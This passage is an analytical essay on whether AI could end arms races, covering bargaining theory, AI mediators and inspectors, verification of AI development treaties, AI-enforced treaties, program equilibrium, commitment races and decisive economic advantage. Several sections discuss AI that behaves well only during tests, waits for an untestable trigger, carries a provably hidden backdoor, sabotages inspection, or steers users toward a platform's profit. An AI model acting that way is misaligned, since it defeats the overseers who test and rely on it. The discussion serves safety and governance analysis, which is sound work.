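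The theorem covers any procedure that an AI could invent. In any procedure, each side acts on its secret value. A mediator could instead ask each side for its value and then act as that side would have acted. The result would be the same, and neither side would have a reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to examine only procedures that ask for the values directly, and they showed that keeping both sides honest always means giving up some good trades. Negotiating faster doesn't change what either side gains by lying. Forethought accepts that such theorems rule out a perfect mediator, and aims for one that is rarely worth deceiving.

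Removing friction can even destroy information. Shahidi and colleagues point out that once AI can write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort, employers receive far more of them and can no longer tell from a letter whether the applicant wants the job. States that prove their resolve through actions that require sacrifice face the same problem. If an AI agent can hold out for months without any sacrifice, the other side learns nothing about the state's resolve from the delay.

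An outsider could close the gap by paying the two sides to be honest, but in this example the payments would average 1/6, as much as the trade itself is worth. The gap also disappears when everyone knows that a deal exists. If the seller's value lies between 0 and 1 and the buyer's lies between 1 and 2, a price of 1 always suits both. A race is therefore easier to settle when it is obviously ruinous for both sides than when either side might secretly expect to win.

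Bargaining over many issues at once is more promising, and AI would be well suited to it. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that when two parties have many similar and unrelated issues to settle, a mediator can ration their claims. With a hundred issues, the mediator might let each side call only 25 vital. A side that exaggerates one claim then has to give up another it cares about more. As the number of issues grows, the loss from private information shrinks towards zero. The method works less well when one issue, such as who leads in nuclear weapons, matters more than all the rest together.

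The parties could also let a mediator inspect the facts itself instead of relying on what they say. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* proposes running a language model on hardware that prevents even the computer's owner from seeing what happens inside, and uses safety talks between AI laboratories as an example. In 1904, such a mediator could have read Japan's war plans, reported only the odds to Russia and then deleted everything. Russia would still have had to believe that the plans were genuine and the mediator competent. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today.

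### Holdouts and unequal or unfaithful agents

When a deal needs everyone's consent, each party can threaten to block it unless given a larger share. Krier gives the example of a developer who needs every homeowner in a neighbourhood to agree. He suggests that the homeowners form a "bargaining club", in which each privately tells a piece of software the least they would accept, and the software makes the developer a single offer at a common price. Krier argues that the homeowners then do best by answering honestly, because overstating a minimum can prevent the deal but doesn't increase anyone's payment.

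This works for most of the homeowners, but not for the one whose minimum sets the price. Suppose 99 of them would accept $10,000 and one wants $500,000. If all must agree and all receive the same amount, the developer has to pay $50 million. If the software instead pays each homeowner their own minimum, the cost falls to $1.49 million, but then everyone gains by inflating their minimum. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that when every member of a group has a veto and a private value, the chance of reaching even a clearly worthwhile deal can fall towards zero as the group grows.

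Krier also proposes taxing owners on whatever value they claim, so that anyone who says a house is worth $10 million pays tax on $10 million. This would discourage absurd claims in a city, which can collect the tax, but no one can tax a state for demanding an absurd price to sign an agreement. States have usually got around holdouts by starting without them, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, and then making it costly to stay out.

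Better negotiators could also make bargains more lopsided. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, and the agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In parallel runs, employees with a stronger model got better terms than those with a weaker one, who didn't notice that they had done worse. Krier thinks such differences will fade as agents become cheap, and suggests vouchers for people who can't afford one. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure, because an agent that performs better with more computing power may cost more when more is at stake.

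This inequality could prevent talks between rival states altogether. A government behind in AI would have good reason to suspect that any deal proposed by an AI favoured the country that built the AI. It might refuse to negotiate through AI, or try to catch up first, giving both sides another thing to race over. Access also matters inside countries. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense, and companies could use them to fix prices.

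An agent may also misstate what its principal wants, and this becomes more likely when a deal has many parts. If an agent judges each of twenty preferences correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all twenty right only 36% of the time. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain for consumers and merchants, and some agents overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals. A government is harder to represent than a shopper, because its finance and defence ministries may want different things.

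Some agents will favour interests other than their users'. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that people bring with them from one that a shopping platform lends them. The borrowed agent may know the platform better, but it may also steer customers towards whatever profits the platform. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* observes that a happy customer can't tell whether the agent found the best offer. A commenter on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, a forum version of Forethought's proposals, worried that negotiators built on the same model would share its blind spots and favouritism. If both sides' agents make the same mistake, neither will correct the other.

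### Which races could cheaper bargaining end?

Easier bargaining would help most in stag hunts, where the parties only need to find each other, agree on a plan and trust that the others will follow it. AI agents could collect pledges that take effect only once enough people have made them, so nobody has to go first. Such a tool is more useful when there are many parties, because a handful of governments can already talk to each other directly.

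In a prisoner's dilemma, the deal is often easy to find, but each side would gain by signing it and then breaking it. Coase's laundry could sue a factory that took the money and never fitted the filter, and Krier accepts that his system needs courts. He also discusses what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem, the idea that the powerful and the powerless could bargain their way to efficient government. It fails because no one can make a ruler keep a promise. Krier hopes that public records of every bargain would make breaking one politically damaging. Such records might restrain a government that answers to voters, but that government has less reason to trust them when its rival doesn't answer to voters.

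Better negotiators can't solve the problem of shifting power either. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, anyone could have calculated a deal that suited both states, but A would have had no reason to keep it in the second year.

Large groups pose a different difficulty. In Olson's group of a thousand, an AI agent that serves its owner well will advise against contributing. The members could each agree to contribute only if everyone else does, but then any one of them could block the deal by holding out for better terms. If the deal requires only 900 contributors, everyone will want to be among the hundred who don't contribute. AI agents could negotiate over those hundred places very quickly, but the speed wouldn't make anyone more willing to give one up.

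Even in a stag hunt, distrust limits what a pledge can achieve, because a rival that meant to cheat would sign the pledge too. Each side therefore needs evidence of what the other is doing.

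## Can AI make agreements checkable and binding?

An inspector who can confirm that a rival is keeping an agreement usually learns other things too. Someone who checks how a company trains its AI models will see code that its competitors want, and someone who counts missiles learns where to target them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure one side can endanger the other. An AI inspector might avoid this problem, because it could read everything and report only whether the rival is complying.

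### An inspector that forgets

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. The two sides first agree on an AI model, the exact question to ask it, what it may read and which answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, but the business wants to protect its trade secrets. The model examines the business's code and database, answers yes or no, and keeps no memory of what it read.

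A long series of such answers can reveal a lot, even if each one reveals little. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility among a million, so the two sides would have to agree on the number of questions in advance.

Both sides also need to know that the machine is running the agreed model, that it retains nothing, and that the model is competent and honest. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into a chip, X-raying it to check it against its blueprint, and running it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Cutting the power would wipe the chip's memory. But none of this helps if a government shows the inspector a fake, harmless set of records and keeps the real ones elsewhere, so someone still has to check that the records are complete.

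Parts of this already exist. The kind of hardware proposed for AI mediators, which keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner, can also issue a signed statement of which program is running. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which run many large AI models, couldn't guarantee that data in memory stayed private or that a model would forget it. Operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off between uses. A full check also requires a model that both sides can examine, and a party with a copy of the model could cheat by searching in private for inputs that fool it.

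The model must also be good at the job. The same researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check whether linked points in a coloured network always had different colours. It was right only 35% of the time and approved 14% of the correct colourings. Models have improved greatly since then, and even this one did better when it wrote a program to do the checking.

Cryptography can do some of the checking when claims are precise. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a claim without learning anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) applies this to AI systems' claims about confidential data, such as a claim that an employee's medical records show fitness to work at heights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to test whether a declared model produced an output. The test takes little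 compute and checks only a few points in the record of the model's calculations. It would show which model ran, but not whether the evidence supported the output.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using an AI inspector on AI developers themselves. It would screen all their code for forbidden research and report only possible breaches to human inspectors. Outsiders would have to make sure that the review happened every time, and that the AI couldn't be tricked and wasn't sabotaging the process.

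### What inspectors can check in AI development

Verifying an agreement to slow or stop AI development would take much more than code review. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a developer declares really took place and followed the rules, that known data centres did no other computing, and that no hidden data centres exist. A sensible cheat will target the weakest of these checks, so the whole system is about as reliable as that check.

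| What inspectors look at | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Where new AI chips go | Misses chips already sold |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites look ordinary |
| Power use | Heavy computing | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Chips and network traffic | What a data centre computed | Most designs are untested |
| Training records | Whether a model's declared history is true | Developers might forge them |
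| Staff | Secret projects | Depends on someone talking |

New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

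Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has linked only 15% of them to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can help detect chips that are kept in one place. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, or other chips of equal power, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Someone might also manage to hide a larger site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret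 data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better.

Verification is much more reliable for a ban on only the very largest training runs than for a stricter one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would pass the 10^24 limit in about a month. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27, which would take the same cluster about eighty years to reach, though a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach it in under ten months.

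At known data centres, it is hard to tell what the chips are doing. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI models, but would slow the connections between chips to make large-scale training harder to disguise as ordinary use. Power meters could also help detect training, which draws a lot of power for a long time. But so do climate simulations and financial modelling, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published study of how often a power meter would raise a false alarm. In early work on the problem, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats it as a statistical test of whether a facility is running only its declared work. Inspectors could also record the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would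 tap the outside connection and store evidence for later checks.

Inspectors can spot-check a developer's training records. The developer saves copies of a model at regular points during training, and inspectors rerun some of the stretches in between. If the records for 5% of the stretches are false and rerunning one of those stretches always exposes it, sixty random checks will catch the developer about 95% of the time. But developers may be able to forge records that survive a partial rerun, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

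People are the most readily available source of information. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets countries demand an international inspection of any site at short notice, although Scher notes that no country has ever done so.

Counting chips also misses much of the research that makes AI more efficient. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. But each improvement lets a hidden cluster of a given size do more. AI systems that do AI research would make this worse, because a secret project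 could copy them freely, though inspectors could also watch them far more closely than anyone would be allowed to watch people.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI study, concludes that checking many kinds of agreement is probably feasible with enough political will, but that most of the methods need years of research first. Baker and colleagues similarly found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect a determined state to get around checks on chips and sensors until the research is much further along. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates for one illustrative case that halving the cost of monitoring would let a pause between two AI powers last about 32 months instead of 19.

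### A treaty that AI carries out

Checking doesn't solve the commitment problem, because breaking a promise can pay even when everyone can see it. Writing for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rivals could design AI systems together to embody a compromise, and then give those systems the military power to enforce it. They call the idea speculative. MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, describes how a single dominant power could enforce a constitution in this way and how two countries could adapt the method to a treaty. Put together, their proposals would go roughly like this:

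1. The parties agree on the terms and discuss many unusual cases with the AI, so that it understands what each term is for.
2. They train the AI to have upholding the treaty as its goal.
3. Both sides inspect and test it until they are satisfied that it has no other loyalty.
4. They give it authority over enforcement. All military and police AI in both countries obeys the treaty, stops anyone from building AI that doesn't, and refers disputes to the treaty's AI.
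5. They store copies of the original in several places and restart one from time to time to check whether later versions have drifted.

In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, B attacked because it couldn't trust A to give it 35 next year when A could get away with giving it 20. If the treaty's AI controlled A's army, B would still get its 35 even if A's leaders changed their minds, so B would have no reason to attack.

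Finnveden and his co-authors think that training such an AI would be easier than aligning the most powerful systems. It would need to be only about as capable as a person, and it could be slow and expensive. An AI that enforced a weapons ban wouldn't have to settle every borderline case as its makers would, as long as it stopped flagrant breaches. But a slow AI would be enough only if nobody outside the treaty could build something stronger, so two rivals who signed such a treaty would have to keep everyone else from doing so.

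For the third step, inspectors could place the AI in thousands of simulated crises and see whether it ever betrayed the treaty. The inspectors would have to be at least as capable as the AI, or it might notice flaws in the simulation and behave well only during tests. It could also wait to betray the treaty until it saw a signal that no tester can produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number that nobody knows how to factor. So inspectors would also need to read its internal workings.

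The fifth step is necessary because an AI that learns about a changing world may slowly change its goals too, whereas a fresh copy of the original has had no chance to drift. MacAskill compares consulting such a copy to being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution. A new copy would still need to learn about the dispute, and whoever briefed it could give it a biased account. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest briefing several copies in different ways and having them compare their conclusions.

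### Programs that read each other

A branch of game theory studies a simpler version of this idea, in which each player submits a computer program to choose for them, and each program can read the other before choosing. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could gain by replacing only their own.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each side gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose A submits a program with the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, restrain; otherwise, race". If B submits the same program, both sides show restraint and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program races, and the most B can get is 1. So B submits the same program, and the result is mutual restraint, which wasn't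 an equilibrium when the two sides chose directly.

The rule is fragile because it compares the programs' text. If B's programmer adds a blank line or writes the same rule in another language, the programs no longer match and both sides race. Two governments would be very unlikely to write identical programs without agreeing on one first. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because players can always submit programs that ignore each other and race (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

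Later versions look at what the other program does and ignore how it is written. One of them, called FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will restrain itself, and restrains itself only if it finds one. In 2014 researchers showed that two FairBots will both restrain themselves, rather than get stuck waiting for each other. They used a theorem that the logician Martin Löb had proved in 1955. If a proof existed that both programs restrain themselves, each would find it and do so. The programs can prove this, and Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the claim.

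Searching for proofs can take far too long. Caspar Oesterheld published a simpler solution in 2019. A small fraction of the time, say 5%, his program restrains itself without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain until one restrains itself without running another simulation, which takes about twenty steps on average. Each program in the chain then copies that choice, so both sides get 3. A program that always raced against this one would average 1.2.

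Real software is often too complicated to prove anything about or to simulate fully. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to read the other program and estimate how it will behave. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs for games of this kind and revised them over repeated rounds. Some of the programs were cooperative, some tried only to maximise their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner consider such games a good place to study and encourage cooperation, but the deception matters for treaties, because letting a rival read a program helps only if the rival can understand it and knows that the same program will run.

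### The risk of a hidden goal

Inspectors would find a neural network much harder to read than an ordinary program, because the network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training rather than from rules that someone wrote down. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that whoever trains a model can give it a secret trigger that no practical test of its answers will find. For some simple kinds of model, even someone who can see all the numbers can't find the trigger.

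More encouragingly, in 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal numbers and its training data succeeded, and the fourth, which couldn't, failed. Rivals should therefore train a treaty's AI together from the start, so that each could see all the data and neither had a chance to add a trigger. But the experiment's hidden objective was fairly mild, and a government would try much harder to conceal one.

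Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AI to help people interpret neural networks. Many copies of a capable system could each study a small part of the network, and the parties could choose a design that was easier to interpret even if it performed less well. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to do this could eventually make its AI highly transparent. This leaves open who would build the AI that does the interpreting. A country behind in AI would have to build its own tools or rely on ones it couldn't fully check.

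A hidden goal in the treaty's AI would be worse than a breach of an ordinary treaty, because both sides' armies might end up serving that goal. When one side breaches an ordinary treaty by secretly building missiles, the other still has its own army. Having copies of the AI vote would correct random errors, but all the copies would share the hidden goal.

As a safeguard, each country could build its own treaty AI, and both AIs would have to approve any use of force. If each had a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and the two risks were unrelated, the chance that both had one would be 1%. It could be close to 10% if both countries used the same training methods. Each AI would also have a veto, so an AI that was secretly loyal to its own country could prevent enforcement against that country. The parties could instead start with an AI that only reports breaches and leave the response to governments.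 That would be much safer, but it would give up most of what made the promise binding.

### Rushing to commit first

A party that can make unbreakable promises can also make unbreakable threats. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose A always restrains itself and B does so only half the time. A then gets 1.5 on average and B gets 4. A would still prefer this to mutual racing, which gives it 1. B could therefore commit itself, before any talks, to a program that accepts this deal and races if A refuses, and A's best response would be to accept.

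But A can do the same to B. If both commit before learning what the other has done, each demands 4, neither can back down, and both get 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, named this the commitment races problem in a 2019 forum post. Each side has a reason to bind itself early, perhaps before it has thought about what a fair deal would be, so a technology meant to end races could start a race to commit first.

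One reply is that a demand works only on someone who would give in to it. If B knows that A will refuse any deal forced on it, B gains nothing by committing early. However, A has to establish this before B commits, so A also has to hurry. It might be better for rivals to agree, before either can bind itself, to treat any commitment made outside the talks as a breach. They could also make their commitments conditional, as Oesterheld's program does. If each side offers restraint in return for restraint, both can commit early without harm. This is harder when they disagree about what counts as an equal share.

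Commitment races are likely to be most dangerous when binding promises have just become possible, because one side may be able to make them before the other. Verification can help or harm at that stage, because it makes threats credible as well as fair treaties. A commitment puts pressure on a rival only if the rival can see that it is real.

### Treaties that end

Even a treaty that both sides sign freely may turn out to be a mistake. The two sides might misjudge a danger, or fix shares of power that seem absurd fifty years later. Governments today can break or ignore such a treaty, as many have done. If AI enforced it perfectly, they couldn't, and people born after it was signed would have to live with it.

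The makers of a treaty can plan for this. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made in ways its founders approve of, such as by democratic vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, two-thirds of the members, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, can tighten existing limits on chemicals for everyone. But amending a treaty between two rivals would normally require both to agree, so the side that benefits from a bad bargain could refuse.

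A treaty with an expiry date ends unless both sides renew it, so the side that likes the terms has to offer something to keep them. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", as Gan describes it, has the United States and China pause AI development in 2035 and resume in 2040. An AI that enforced such a pause would need to be as committed to giving up its authority when the pause ended as to using it before then, and inspectors would have to check for this too.

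Expiry dates can fail in two ways. First, the parties may extend the agreement before it expires. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Many people are glad they did, but the same could happen to a worse treaty. MacAskill warns that leaders who are secure for ten years may use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Renewals could similarly make a temporary agreement permanent, especially if the AI that enforces it also advises governments on whether to renew it.

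The second is that the commitment problem returns as the expiry date approaches. In the example based on Fearon's model, a treaty that expired after the first year would not help B, because A would keep its promise for that year and then offer 20 instead of 35. The treaty has to last until the shift in power is over, and with AI advancing quickly, neither side may know when that will be. A country that expected to be far ahead by the expiry date could sign the treaty, wait for it to expire, and then take everything.

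## Could a race end because one side wins or because there is enough for all?

A race can end without a treaty if one side gets so far ahead that the others can't compete, or if everyone becomes so rich that being ahead hardly matters. AI might bring about either. Scott Alexander hoped for victory by a superintelligence that shared human values, but the winner could also be a government, a company or a small group of people.

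### Agreed and imposed singletons

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone. Any of these could end an arms race, because it could stop anyone from arming.

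How a singleton comes about affects who benefits from it. Rivals who agree on one before they know who will be ahead have reason to protect whoever ends up behind, while a side that has already won doesn't need to offer the others anything. Bostrom expects that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly, and warns that creating one by force could be costly and risky while other states are still strong. But an early agreement has to bind the winner after it has won, so it faces the same commitment problem as any treaty between rivals whose power is shifting.

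Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. The trend is real, but it has often reversed. Since 1945, for example, the number of independent states has risen sharply as empires have broken up.

### How a lead could grow by itself

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world. People usually imagine a military lead. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone.

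If two economies both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. AGI could change this. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which each country's growth rate is proportional to its output. For example, if country A starts with 60% of world output and grows at 3% a year, country B, with the other 40%, grows at 2%.

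| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Soon after year 33, the equation gives A infinite output, so it can only describe growth until A reaches some physical limit. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

The table also assumes that the countries don't trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded with each other, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to start with. Davidson thinks an American lead in AI could give the United States that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.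 (A share of one quarter can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.) Britain is a weak precedent, since its share started tiny and peaked at less than a tenth. But the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

The leader would still depend on others for essential goods, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Davidson suggests the leader could withdraw from trade gradually. Even if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, the leader's share of world output would stay the same. If its economy was doubling every year, its output would recover within two years.

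The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines when a temporary lead starts to widen by itself. Its model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology and adopts AI more widely.

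When hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't speed up its own development, the lead widens if the strengths of the two reinforcing effects, multiplied together, exceed the product of the two rates at which the follower catches up. If the follower would otherwise close each gap at a rate of 0.2 a year, that product is 0.04. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, each reinforcing effect has a strength of 0.9, for a product of 0.81, so the lead widens quickly. A hardware shortage slows the leader but may not be enough for the follower to catch up, because the leader can spend its extra income on more chips.

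Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader was at least a hundred times richer within twenty years.

Sytsma stresses that these shares are not probabilities. They also depend heavily on the ranges of values used in the simulations. The most important value is the rate at which a lead in AI quality grows or shrinks by itself. It ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed that better AI would widen its own lead, which guarantees divergence in the model. In the other simulations, the follower caught up more than half the time, and only about 5% produced a hundredfold gap. The results therefore support the narrower claim that a lead is likely to become decisive if AI improves itself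 and the leader can keep most of the improvement from its rivals.

### Why the leader might not get away

Britain once led the world in machinery and the United States in semiconductors, but both leads eroded as others learned to do the same things, according to RAND's article on the report *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to repeat the pattern in January 2025, when its R1 model appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The article cautions that a country can match a rival's best model without matching its economy.

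Davidson considers imitation the best objection to his argument. He says that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a single published graph made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers can train their own models on the outputs of a system they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad. An American system might show German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots could then build more there.

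A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that theft would become much harder once AI systems did the research. No human would know the important secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe, and no human spy could join an all-AI team. This is a good argument about espionage, but it doesn't apply to the German factories, because the leader would be selling the technology there openly. To stop that, its government would have to block sales that made its companies richer.

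How much a lead matters depends on both its length and the speed of growth. If factories and robots can double in number every year, which is roughly what Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, a six-month lead multiplies the leader's stock of them by about 1.4. If they double every month, the same lead multiplies it by 64.

Davidson uses this reasoning to ask whether a single company could outgrow the world. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories, and doubled them every month for nine months, would have $512 trillion. He thought this unlikely, since the company would also need a monopoly on the best AI and a government that didn't intervene. He later revised his estimate upwards because very rapid progress in AI software might come first.

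A rival that can't catch up might attack instead. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, B went to war because it expected to become weaker, and a country facing permanent irrelevance has even more reason to do so. Suppose it expects to end up with 2% of a future world economy if it does nothing. Sabotaging the leader's data centres would cost it the equivalent of 10% of that economy, but would leave the two countries with half each if it worked. On average, the attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than about one in five.

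*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, finds that the danger of such an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. The newsletter Import AI quotes this as the main finding. Winning the race would also bring the greatest benefits under these conditions.

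Sytsma's simulations suggest that a follower can't safely wait to see whether the lead is permanent. Some tested harsh restrictions on the leader's chips and research, starting once the leader was five times richer than the follower. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where AI didn't improve itself, but in only 12% of the cases where it did. It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose such restrictions.

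Some strategists hope to keep the peace through a doctrine called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this would be unstable, because there is no obvious point at which to strike and each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also prevent the attack.

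*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes much of the danger to the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes making a country's AI industry resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state confident that it could survive coming second would have less reason to race or to attack.

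### What is lost when one side wins

A badly run country today can fall behind better-run ones. Its people can leave, foreign ideas can reach those who stay, and its neighbours' success gives reformers an example to cite. Bostrom warns that none of this would help people living under a bad singleton. He suggests a good one might preserve a variety of societies within itself, but nobody could make a bad one do so. He also thinks surveillance and other security technology could make a singleton permanent.

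How a country wins also affects what kind of government wins. Davidson concludes that blocking imitation would take a large effort that most Americans would dislike, since it would make their country poorer and shut out friendly democracies. He thinks the effort is most likely to come from a small group that seized power and used obedient AI to run the state, or from an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. The first possibility is alarming because the group's ability to override companies and voters would help it both win the race and stay in power afterwards.

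Even an elected government might change after winning. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that rulers have always needed workers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people some power over them. If AI and robots did both jobs, elites would have less reason to pay for schools or share power. Carvalho calls this an extreme scenario that may well not happen. If it did, the citizens of the winning country could lose too, and they have little reason to support a race that would benefit only others.

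A victory by an alliance might not end the competition. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. But he thinks that a shared ideology might hold the winners together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

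### When sharing beats fighting

Abundance would end a race by making victory less valuable. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler considers rivals who expect AI to multiply the world's resources a thousandfold. More for one side would still mean less for the other, but each could become hundreds of times richer by sharing. Drexler therefore thinks each side would care much more about getting a substantial share than about getting the largest one. He had already made this argument in a 2018 talk.

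Suppose two equally strong rivals can split 2 units of wealth evenly or fight over them. The winner of a fight gets everything, and the loser is left with 0.1. Later there are 2,000 units to divide, but the loser would still be left with 0.1. If the value of wealth rises with its natural logarithm, each doubling adds the same value, so an extra unit matters less to someone who already has many.

| | 2 units | 2,000 units |
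|---|---|---|
| Value of sharing equally | 0 | 6.9 |
| Average value of fighting | −0.8 | 2.6 |
| Advantage of sharing | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Chance of winning needed to prefer a fight | 77% | 93% |
| Smallest share worth accepting to avoid an even fight | 22% | 0.7% |

As the total grows, sharing becomes more attractive, and even a side that is very likely to win would rather not fight. Generosity also requires less sacrifice. A side that controlled all 2,000 units could give away 1% of them and hardly notice, and the other side would have 20 units instead of its original 1. In the last row, though, a weak rival might accept a tiny share to avoid a fight, so abundance can make peace easier to reach even when the terms are unfair.

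The case for abundance as a cure depends on diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the value of wealth rises in direct proportion to its amount. Sharing 2 units is then worth 1 to each side, and fighting is worth 1.05 on average. With 2,000 units, sharing is worth 1,000 and fighting is worth 1,000.05, so fighting is slightly better in both cases. If war destroyed a tenth of the total, sharing would be better at either size.

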